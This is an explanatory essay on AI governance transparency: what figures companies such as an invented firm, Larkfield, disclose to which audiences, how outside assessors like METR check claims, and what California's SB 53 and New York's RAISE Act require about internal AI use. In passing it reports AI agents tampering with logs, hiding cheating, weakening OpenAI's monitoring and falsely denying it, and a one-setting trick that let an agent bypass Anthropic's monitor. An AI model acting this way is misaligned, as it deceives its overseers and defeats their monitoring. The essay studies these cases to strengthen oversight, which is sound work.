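Whoever enforces a rule about internal AI work needs the company's figures. At Larkfield, the invented company, experts used to review 95% of training-pipeline changes and now review 60%. A regulator who saw this could ask Larkfield to restore the reviews. A rival might conclude that Larkfield's agents now need less checking, and loosen its own rules to keep up. An intruder could learn that a harmful change has a fair chance of getting through.

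### What each audience could do with the facts

The public can put pressure on a company or a government. Customers can switch suppliers, journalists can compare a new statement with an old one, and academics can find mistakes that nobody at the company noticed. But few people can interpret figures such as review rates, and an honest company may attract more criticism than a secretive one. Publishing information also gives it to rivals and attackers, and the company can't take it back.

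Third-party assessors can handle more detail, because they know what to ask and can promise to keep secrets. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about a company's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules protect the company but make the assessment harder. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) writes that when METR studied internal agents at four companies, only a tiny group of its staff could discuss all the evidence for months, and new considerations came up as soon as that group could talk to more people.

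Assessors may also go easy on a company whose cooperation they need. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it let any company withdraw from the study without explanation, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions.

A regulator with legal authority can demand answers from an unwilling company and order it to change its practices. But the regulator could also leak the answers or use them to favour one company. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on games in which players act out a race to build advanced AI, supports compulsory transparency even if only officials see what companies disclose. It argues that people who rely on public sources are likely to have a limited or mistaken picture.

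Security agencies can warn a company about spies, help protect its models, and prepare for a new hacking ability before criminals have it. But an agency that also spies on other countries may want to keep such an ability for itself, so it shouldn't be the only part of government that knows about it.

Rival companies would probably understand the information best. They can use it to copy a good way of monitoring agents or recognise a dangerous shortcut, but they can also use it to copy a faster training method.

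A company's own board and staff can act soonest, and reports to them rarely need redactions. OpenAI's leaders might have kept its cybersecurity tests on hold in July if they had known what one of its teams had noticed in May. Sharing a full report internally still has risks, because employees can take what they know to a rival and directors may own shares that would fall on bad news. But it does little harm compared with sharing the report outside the company.

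*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, divides the results of biological safety tests into facts for the public, facts for trusted experts and facts that stay private. By default, information reaches a wider group only when there is high confidence that sharing it is safe. This rule makes sense for details that could help someone make a pathogen, but less sense for the share of changes that people review, because few people could do harm with that number.

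### The costs, and what reduces them

Charnock and colleagues propose four main ways to reduce the drawbacks of disclosure: publish only summaries, wait before publishing, share details under confidentiality agreements, and file them privately with regulators. These methods protect trade secrets and security details fairly well but do much less to reduce the other drawbacks.

A detailed account of where a company uses its models could reveal its methods or give a rival a new idea. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies tell the public only the general kinds of work their models do, such as coding or generating training data, and give trusted assessors the details. They would also let a company tell regulators immediately how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay. A delay works for facts like this because they stay true, but it works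 poorly for a fall in expert review, since the unreviewed changes may be part of a finished model by the time the public hears about them.

Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of each of their 14 metrics. Staff surveys about productivity rank low, while AI's part in major decisions and the division of computing power rank high because they reveal strategy. For several of the more sensitive metrics, they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. With so few frontier developers, though, a published average gives a lot away, because any company can subtract its own figure:

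others' average = (n × industry average − own figure) ÷ (n − 1)

If four companies' figures average 70% and one company's figure is 90%, that company can work out that the other three average about 63%. With only two companies, each could work out the other's exact figure. Rivals would then know more than the public, for whom the average is intended.

Some details would help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, get past a company's controls. Charnock and colleagues say that describing how a company shapes a model's behaviour generally doesn't expose specific weaknesses, but describing safeguards such as monitors can. A company could tell the public that its monitor catches 80% of staged sabotage, and describe the 20% it misses only to assessors and regulators. Charnock and colleagues recommend sending such details through the secure channels that auditors use in other industries. Each additional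 recipient still increases the risk of theft.

A duty to publish can also make companies less willing to look for problems. If Larkfield has to report every serious defect, its managers may prefer not to search the old code. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors could keep their reviews confidential, which would spare the company public embarrassment. But they concede that no summary or private filing can stop a regulator from finding the company's practices inadequate, which the managers may fear most.

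Putting outsiders inside the company could make this worse. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that independent experts with the same access as employees should write the company's risk report. It also warns that staff might then share less evidence of risk with each other, because it could end up in the report. Charnock and colleagues answer that finding problems early is in a company's own interest. That is true over several years, but less persuasive to a team that wants to start a training run soon. A better remedy is to require companies to look for problems as well as report what they find, so that a company that stopped looking would be breaking a rule. For example, the rule could set how many planted errors a company must use to test its reviewers each quarter.

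Charnock and colleagues leave the question of how much staff time reporting would take for later work. They expect most of the effort to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse system cards, test results and the confidential filings that some states require. Their expectation seems right for routine figures but optimistic for anything sensitive. Cotra describes how managers, lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers to METR's questions before METR saw them. Reporting can also take safety researchers away from fixing the problems they report.

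*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* accepts that full reports with outside review would be somewhat expensive. It suggests companies could run trials now and start full reporting later, perhaps once AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is about right, Anthropic has probably passed that point.

Finally, disclosure can falsely reassure people. Those who read that experts review 95% of changes may relax, even if the experts only glance at each one. Summaries make this worse by removing details that might have made a reader suspicious. Charnock and colleagues add that a company could point to a rival's weaker practices to justify its own.

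Readers are less likely to be misled if they know what is missing. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that each company publish its rules for redaction and flag any cut that hides important evidence about risk. Outside experts with no financial stake would say whether the cuts were reasonable. METR's study of four companies fell short of this standard because it explicitly noted only the redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions.

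### Whether the news would spur rivals on

Companies may automate their research faster if they learn that a competitor has automated its own. Charnock and colleagues consider the overall risk of a faster race minimal, because disclosure would also help regulators and assessors oversee the companies. There is a theoretical reason to take the risk more seriously than they do.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which companies take fewer precautions to improve their chances of winning a race. In a simple version, two companies each have an ability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each chooses a level of safety in the same range. The company with the higher ability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Each company cares only about winning without a disaster.

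If each company knows both companies' abilities, the leader's safety can't exceed its lead, because the other company could then take fewer precautions and overtake it. When abilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3, so the winner's average safety is also 1/3. If neither company knows even its own ability, each does best by choosing a safety level of 1/2, where the gain from a slightly safer win exactly balances the lower chance of winning.

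chance of disaster when both know = 1 − 1/3 = 67%

chance of disaster when neither knows = 1 − 1/2 = 50%

In this model, knowledge makes the race more dangerous because close competitors discover how close they are. But real companies already know a good deal about where they stand. They know their own models, can test each other's products, and hire each other's staff. They also advertise their progress, as when OpenAI announced its automated research intern and Anthropic published its 26% figure in the same month. A confidential filing about code review would hardly reveal more to a rival than those announcements did.

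Secrecy may also do more to keep citizens uninformed than to hold back a determined competitor, who may steal the information. Theft of models or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in the simulation games, and it often surprised other players. This is weaker evidence than a record of real thefts, because the games show what the players thought a government or company would do.

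The model also deals with what companies know about their rivals' abilities, while much of what outsiders need to know is about precautions. If Larkfield's managers suspect that everyone else has stopped reviewing code, they have a reason to stop too. Learning that rivals still review 90% of changes would remove that reason, but a figure of 30% would strengthen it. Sharing facts about precautions is therefore most likely to calm a race when regulators can stop companies from copying the least careful one. Facts about speed and methods are riskier to share and can more often stay with regulators and assessors.

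### Opening almost all research to everyone

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, would go much further. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, proposes that the United States and China jointly regulate the most advanced AI development under what it calls total research transparency. This roughly means that anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and experimental results, and could pay for computing power to run the same experiments. Model weights, customer data and a few other sensitive items would stay secret, and even the researchers could not see the weights.

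To protect the weights, the plan would limit data leaving the research sites to about one megabyte a second, so a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to transfer. The plan would also put everything that left on a public record.

Cotra likes the idea of total research transparency because companies are hard to assess without it. METR had to show in advance how each question bore on the risk of AI misbehaving, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. In a footnote to *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra recalls a friend comparing this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" Cotra also notes that the METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring worked alone and had to act normally in meetings with a manager. With open research, outsiders could examine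 the work directly and discuss what they found. Researchers at competing companies could point out violations as they happened, and it would be much harder to hide a secret loyalty in a model.

Cotra also calls the plan "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside auditing, the kind of work METR does.

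The AI Futures Project argues that openness would slow the race because companies couldn't keep an advantage that their rivals could see. For example, a company might now try to make its models more capable by letting them reason in a form people can't read, for fear that a rival will do it first. Under the plan, it would see that no rival was trying this, and it would have to share any gain with all of them. The argument is sound for methods that are easy to copy, but weaker for advantages such as large collections of training tasks, which rivals can't rebuild quickly from a description.

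Openness would also spread dangerous methods to people outside the agreement. The project very roughly guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% if auditors released redacted reports, and 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed sites. It accepts the extra leakage because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. It also proposes that regulators ban the most dangerous lines of research, so there would be less to leak.

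That reply depends on the agreement holding. If it broke down after a year, every rival and covert project would keep what it had learned, and no government could make the algorithms secret again. Without an agreement, publishing everything would probably speed up the companies that are behind without restraining the leaders.

Critics also object that a small elite would decide which research to allow. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project replies that the evidence behind each ban would be public. Outsiders could then argue against a bad ban, which is better than secret decisions, but American and Chinese regulators would still make the choice. Total transparency also gives companies a strong reason not to run tests that might embarrass them, because they couldn't hide the results.

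### Giving competitors the internal models

A narrower proposal, internal model transparency, would have companies share their models instead of their methods. To make racing to automate research less profitable, it would require any company that uses a model internally to let researchers at rival companies use it too.

Suppose one company builds an excellent coding model and uses it to develop a better model for science. At present, the coding model gives that company an advantage. Under the proposal, a rival with better scientific data could use the same coding model and might produce the better science model. Each company would then have less reason to pay for research automation and more reason to wait for someone else to do it. Companies seem to value such access, since Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in August 2025 after OpenAI's staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools.

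Safety teams at other companies could also test a model before the public sees it. Such testing might have revealed some of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The rule would need less inspection than total transparency, because a regulator would mainly have to check that rivals get the same model as the company's own staff. That would still be hard, because a company could supply a weakened version or charge an absurd price.

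The proposal would probably speed up AI progress at first, because slower companies would immediately get better tools. Coding models earn a lot of money from customers, so companies would keep building them even if the models gave them no research advantage. Also, a model with dangerous hacking abilities would be available to thousands more people, any of whom might misuse it or lose a password.

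Sharing models with rivals could make it harder for one company to pull far ahead. But rivals who can use Larkfield's model still don't know whether anyone reviews the changes it makes to Larkfield's training pipeline, so sharing models can't replace reporting on autonomy and controls.

### One figure, six audiences

Charnock and colleagues see minimal cost in revealing the share of pipeline changes that experts review and the methods of review. They suggest that a fuller version, which also counted the defects found, might belong in private summaries for regulators. For Larkfield's 60%, a reasonable division would be:

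| Audience | What Larkfield provides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Board and staff | Exact figure and a list of unreviewed changes | They can restore review the same day |
| Third-party assessor | Exact figure and a sample of changes, under a confidentiality agreement | It can judge whether the reviews are thorough |
| Regulator | Exact figure, number of changes and defects found | It can order more review and compare companies |
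| Security agency | Nothing routinely; details if unreviewed changes affect security | It can help protect the models |
| Public | A range of 50–75%, with a definition of review | People can notice a large fall and ask about it |
| Rivals | The same range as the public | They can compare standards without seeing methods |

A range can hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. If the next band were 75–90%, a fall from 89% to 76% would not show, while a fall from 76% to 74% would look important. Larkfield could also aim for the bottom of a band. Publishing the exact figure would avoid both problems, and an attacker would gain little from knowing that the share was 60% instead of somewhere between 50% and 75%. The best argument for the range is that exact figures encourage people to rank companies that define review differently, but that argument mostly stops applying once companies share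 a definition.

Telling the public nothing would be hard to justify. Larkfield could truthfully keep saying that people supervise its models while the share of changes they review fell from 95% to 60% and then to 20%. The regulator would know about the decline, but if it did nothing, the public would have no reason to ask why.

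## How outsiders can check what a company says

Larkfield could publish an exact review rate and define every term, and the rate could still be wrong. If it reported that experts review 95% of changes to its training pipeline when the true share was 60%, customers and journalists could not check the figure, because the records of who read each change are inside the company. This could happen without anyone lying, for example if a script mistakenly counted automated approvals as human ones.

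An assessor can review Larkfield's own case for the 95% figure, reading how the company arrived at it and asking for the evidence. An assessor can also investigate independently, choosing the questions and collecting the data, for instance by looking up who read each change in a random sample. Or a team of outsiders can supervise continuously, working inside the company as its rules and systems change.

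Even a small investigation can reveal a lot about a simple claim like this one. Suppose assessors pick 20 changes at random. If experts review only 60% of all changes, there is a 95% chance that at least five of the 20 had no expert review. If experts review 95%, that chance is below 0.3%. But the assessors need a complete list of changes to sample from, and they depend on Larkfield to provide it.

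### Reviewing the company's own case

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, or actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, describes what Anthropic shared with METR: the unredacted report, a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, sample data from earlier tests, and interviews with key employees. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on, though it couldn't publish the answers.

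METR agreed that the risk was low. It was less convinced by Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, because a model might act on bad goals "instinctively", without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to catch. The exchange also improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised the report.

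METR also compared the redacted and unredacted versions. The cuts were small, Anthropic had marked each one in place, and METR thought they struck a reasonable balance between commercial secrecy and the public interest. The only cuts that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how much the models differed from each other and from earlier ones. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic's final report described what kind of evidence METR had seen on this point, so readers knew where they were relying on METR's word.

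The May 2026 review was much more critical. In its February report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. It based this partly on a survey of employees about their use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In its 2025 trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

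A small sample is weak evidence that something is rare. Suppose a company asks 15 researchers whether a model could do their job, and all 15 say no. If 18% of its researchers would have said yes, a random sample of 15 would miss all of them about one time in 20. One miscounted answer also matters in a survey that small.

METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's tests had found that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. The public's experience with Opus 4.6 therefore helped check the company's claim, which couldn't happen with a model that stayed internal.

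Reviewers of this kind also depend on a company to write a detailed case, because general statements give them much less to criticise. By November 2026, METR's *Updates* page listed five reviews of developers' risk reports, and all five were of Anthropic's reports.

### Investigating independently

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that METR would begin assessing the AI industry as a whole at regular intervals. The first result was the Frontier Risk Report, the study of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided what non-public information METR could disclose in the public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication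 but, unlike with some of METR's earlier reports, had no right to approve it.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security measures. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

Company-wide assessments also cover models that stay internal, which assessments of a single model at its launch miss. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic company-wide assessments much more promising than launch assessments for judging the risk of misaligned AI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because those problems began much earlier in development.

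Investigators with inside access can find faults that the company doesn't know about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes one that a METR employee found while attacking Anthropic's monitoring in March. The monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, and an agent could change one setting to get a different label and avoid the monitor entirely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A questionnaire would probably not have revealed it, since an employee could have sincerely answered that the company monitored its agents.

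Investigators still depend on the company for their material. When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face case at OpenAI, they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much to read that they had to leave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could have refused them more time, but it agreed to two more visits to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data, extending the work from two days to six.

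### Supervising continuously

An investigation's results soon go out of date, because companies keep giving their agents new tools and permissions. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and think these should already be continuous. Regulators in other industries do something similar. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

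Under one proposal, assessors would examine at least how a company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. The assessors would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information from the report but not embarrassing findings, and the assessors would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. Serious problems that the company failed to fix would go to its board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

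In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to host outside evaluators permanently, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators employee-like access as well. By mid-October, six METR employees had desks and company equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions, though EconoTimes says it can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic did have a veto over a review that METR published five days after the announcement, so the terms seem to vary between projects.

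METR set out its own terms on redaction in October. Under those terms, as applied in its November assessment, METR may say whether the company has redacted anything and whether any finding depends significantly on what is missing. This helps keep redactions from going unnoticed, but it can't replace the missing evidence.

A resident team can't guarantee that a company is safe. Six people can examine only a tiny sample of what Anthropic's agents do, and they may choose the wrong sample. They also have no power to stop a training run. METR wrote that its four-company study "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and having assessors in the building doesn't provide that by itself.

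Companies have reasons to hesitate about letting assessors in. Assessors might overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work, and a court might order the disclosure of what they write. Charnock and colleagues note that a court made the US bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. Employees might also move awkward discussions to places where the assessors can't follow them. A company can reduce the risk to its trade secrets with separate offices and limited access, but if it limits access too far, the assessors will see only what it has prepared for them.

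### Verifying claims or producing evidence

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would organise this work around a company's safety claims, which assessors would try to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks it is too early to make that the main task. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to do well on them. In Cotra's view, companies and outside investigators should first produce far more evidence about the risk and how companies manage it. The investigators would work like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking for creative ways to test them.

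The assessors would also publish as much of the evidence as they could. Readers would still have to trust that the assessors weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra expects three benefits. AI companies could learn about each other's methods in enough detail to try them. Scientists outside the companies, who have different incentives, could help decide what the safety standards should be. And everyone could judge the assessors. If an assessor publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't easily tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one, so a company could get away with choosing a lenient assessor.

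The investigation of the Hugging Face case came fairly close to this ideal. Cotra, who worked on it, says a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as the investigators can. The report explained their methods but left out their code and the prompts they had given to AI agents.

GovAI's September paper on the intelligence explosion emphasizes compulsory oversight more. The paper suggests that governments consider requiring standard reports on automated research, and that they fund more outside measurement. Governments could also require independent bodies to evaluate models before companies use them internally, or place auditors or supervisors inside some companies. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose models are best at AI research.

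The two proposals are compatible, since auditors inside a company could produce the evidence Cotra wants. But auditors need a standard like the detailed rules nuclear inspectors use, and there is no agreed test for a claim that catastrophic risk from AI is "very low". Cotra's approach works better for such claims. Auditors could already check countable facts, such as whether a monitor covers all agents or whether experts review 95% of pipeline changes, and there is little reason to wait for the science to mature. Companies with bad figures are unlikely to volunteer for audits, so governments may have to require them.

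The more access assessors have, the harder it is to publish the evidence they see. In October 2025, METR reviewed a document that Anthropic had written largely for publication, and few redactions were needed. A year later, METR was studying the company's research methods in depth, and the redactions were extensive. Cotra accepts that assessors can't be fully transparent while companies have secrets to protect. Where the public can't see the evidence, a second assessor, independent of the first, could at least examine the same material and say whether it reached the same conclusion.

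### How independent the assessors are

Blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that it has no authority Anthropic can't revoke. METR says it has staff with "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many METR employees who deal with Anthropic would fail the independence rules for accountants.

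The strongest of these points is that Anthropic can end the access. A bank can't dismiss its federal supervisors, but an AI company that admits assessors voluntarily can stop admitting them. An assessor who expects to need the company's help next year therefore has a reason to be lenient this year. One reader commented that an assessor needs the relationship more than the company needs the assessment. In its four-company study, METR let companies withdraw silently and set what it calls "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions.

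Companies may find it harder to punish outside evaluators for criticism by ending their access. Anthropic has publicly promised to host evaluators, so removing them would now be embarrassing if they were free to disclose it. A contract could guarantee access for a fixed period and require the company to announce any early end to it. Neither a public promise nor a contract would give evaluators a supervisor's legal powers.

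A company's right to redact threatens assessors' independence less when assessors can say that they disagree with a redaction. In 2025, METR commented publicly on whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. Assessors should always have the right to comment like this, because companies can describe almost any detail of their research as commercially sensitive.

Free use of AI models is another form of dependence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens (the units in which companies charge for use of their models). METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Assessors need powerful models to read through huge numbers of agent transcripts,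 so losing the free tokens could slow them down or cost them a lot. METR could pay for some tokens out of the $71 million it has raised, or a public fund could cover them, so that companies wouldn't be giving free tokens to their own assessors.

People also move between AI companies and the organisations that assess them. An assessor who hopes for a job at Anthropic may soften a finding, and one who leaves for a rival may take Anthropic's secrets along. A waiting period before either move would help. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating assessors and making them disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. They oppose excluding everyone who has had a connection with an AI company, which seems right, because few other people know how these companies work.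 Still, long waiting periods would make it harder to recruit for an already small field.

METR criticized the February report, and in November it disagreed with Anthropic again, about the company's early warning threshold. This is only partial evidence that METR doesn't simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear, because outsiders can't see the criticisms an assessor decided to leave out. Gyges is right that METR can't act as a regulator. It is more useful as a source of evidence that a regulator could act on, if there were one.

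Having several assessors would also help, since they could criticise each other's work and any one friendship would matter less. Anthropic is working with METR, the non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

### What employees can reveal

Employees can tell outsiders things that neither the company nor its chosen assessors would. In January 2025, METR called for much stronger whistleblower protection to give the public some assurance that companies were following their own policies. An employee at Larkfield might know that reviewers approve changes without reading them, or that a manager has told the team to stop looking for old defects, even if the company's figures look normal.

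A whistleblower is much less useful for measuring how common a problem is. Someone on one team may see ten careless approvals without knowing whether other teams do the same. They may also misunderstand a project's purpose or have a grudge. They may be unable to produce documents without breaking a confidentiality agreement, and some will describe their worries only in general terms to avoid legal trouble. *Out of control*, by the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, reports on a researcher who quit and warned of an existential risk to humanity. A warning like that is a reason to look more closely at a company, but it doesn't tell an assessor which system to examine.

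A lack of whistleblower complaints is hard to interpret. During its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it. But a company can report only the complaints it knows about, and employees who fear for their jobs may not make any. Complaints may also become rarer as AI agents replace the engineers who might have made them.

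Whistleblowers and resident assessors could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues expect that employees may tell resident assessors about concerns they haven't raised with management. If an engineer at Larkfield mentioned over lunch that nobody reads the pipeline changes any more, an assessor could pull 20 of them that afternoon to see whether anyone had read them, without having to reveal who prompted the check.

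## What the law requires about internal use

An assessor can look through a company's code reviews only if the company agrees, but a law can require reports from every company that meets its definition, including unwilling ones. California has had such a law since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The EU also regulates the most capable models, though lawyers disagree about whether its rules apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

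The state laws define the models they cover by the number of calculations used to train them. The threshold in California and New York is 10^26.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to report | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties for models that pose systemic risk |
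| What they report about internal use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments; critical safety incidents | The same | How they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate models; serious incidents |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets; incidents within 15 days | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts; incidents within 72 hours | When a model goes on the market, and after material changes |
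| What the public sees | The company's safety framework; a yearly anonymised report on incidents | The same, plus a list of registered developers | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places most of its duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the law's threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also cover the security of unreleased models' weights and the use of outside assessors.

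A company must then follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Suppose Larkfield's framework promised that experts would review at least 90% of changes to its training pipeline. When the share fell to 60%, Larkfield would be breaking the law. If the framework promised only "appropriate human oversight", the same drop probably wouldn't break the law. Because SB 53 lets companies decide what to promise, a cautious lawyer would advise Larkfield to be vague. The maximum fine per violation is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

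The framework is still useful to the public because it is hard to weaken quietly. If Larkfield replaced the 90% promise with a vaguer one, it would have to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

The reports on internal use go only to the state. Companies must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs companies to a confidential portal for these summaries. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it has no similar provision for the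 summaries.

As Charnock and colleagues note, SB 53 doesn't specify what companies should disclose about internal deployments. One company might report how long its agents work unsupervised and what share of their changes an expert reads. Another might say only that it considered the risk and found it low. Officials would learn much more from the first summary, but both companies could argue that they had complied.

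The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the subject further, to a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

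Much of this depends on autonomy and controls, so a careful summary would have to discuss both. The requirement mostly doesn't cover concentration of power. An executive who used a secret model to spy on a regulator would cause too little physical or financial damage to count. Even a very destructive cyberattack that the executive had the model carry out might not meet the second condition, because a person would be directing the model throughout.

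### Which incidents companies would have to report

A company must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Most of the incidents of 2026 would probably not have qualified as critical safety incidents under the law. Three of the law's four types require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

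The Medicare intrusion doesn't seem to fit any of the four, since nobody was hurt and OpenAI did not report that the agent had deceived it. The Hugging Face case is closer, because the agents tried to hide their cheating and tamper with logs during a test of hacking rather than of deception. The two cases from October fit best, because agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring and one of them falsely denied it. But OpenAI could argue that the agents had misunderstood their instructions and that the risk of a catastrophe was no higher than before.

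Even if California's and New York's reporting deadlines had applied, they might not have helped the victims. OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. Counting from that date, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August and California's 15 days on 27 August, both at least two weeks before OpenAI told the Australian agency. But the reports would have gone to state offices in the United States, which would then have had to decide whether to warn Australia.

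Outsiders may learn more from employees protected by SB 53 than from these reports. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't forbid them from telling the attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so, if they reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law. An engineer at Larkfield who noticed that nobody read the pipeline changes might not have a job that qualifies, but could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share what it receives with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

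### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act copies much of SB 53 word for word, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents, so it would reveal roughly the same things. Several differences, however, favour the regulator.

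A company needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to choose a reasonable schedule. The 72-hour period for reporting an incident starts when the company has enough information to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company therefore couldn't wait until it had finished investigating, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. It would have to send a first report and amend it later.

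New York can also pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. This would let more officials compare companies and make it harder for one office to withhold a worrying report, but it would also give attackers more places to look for it.

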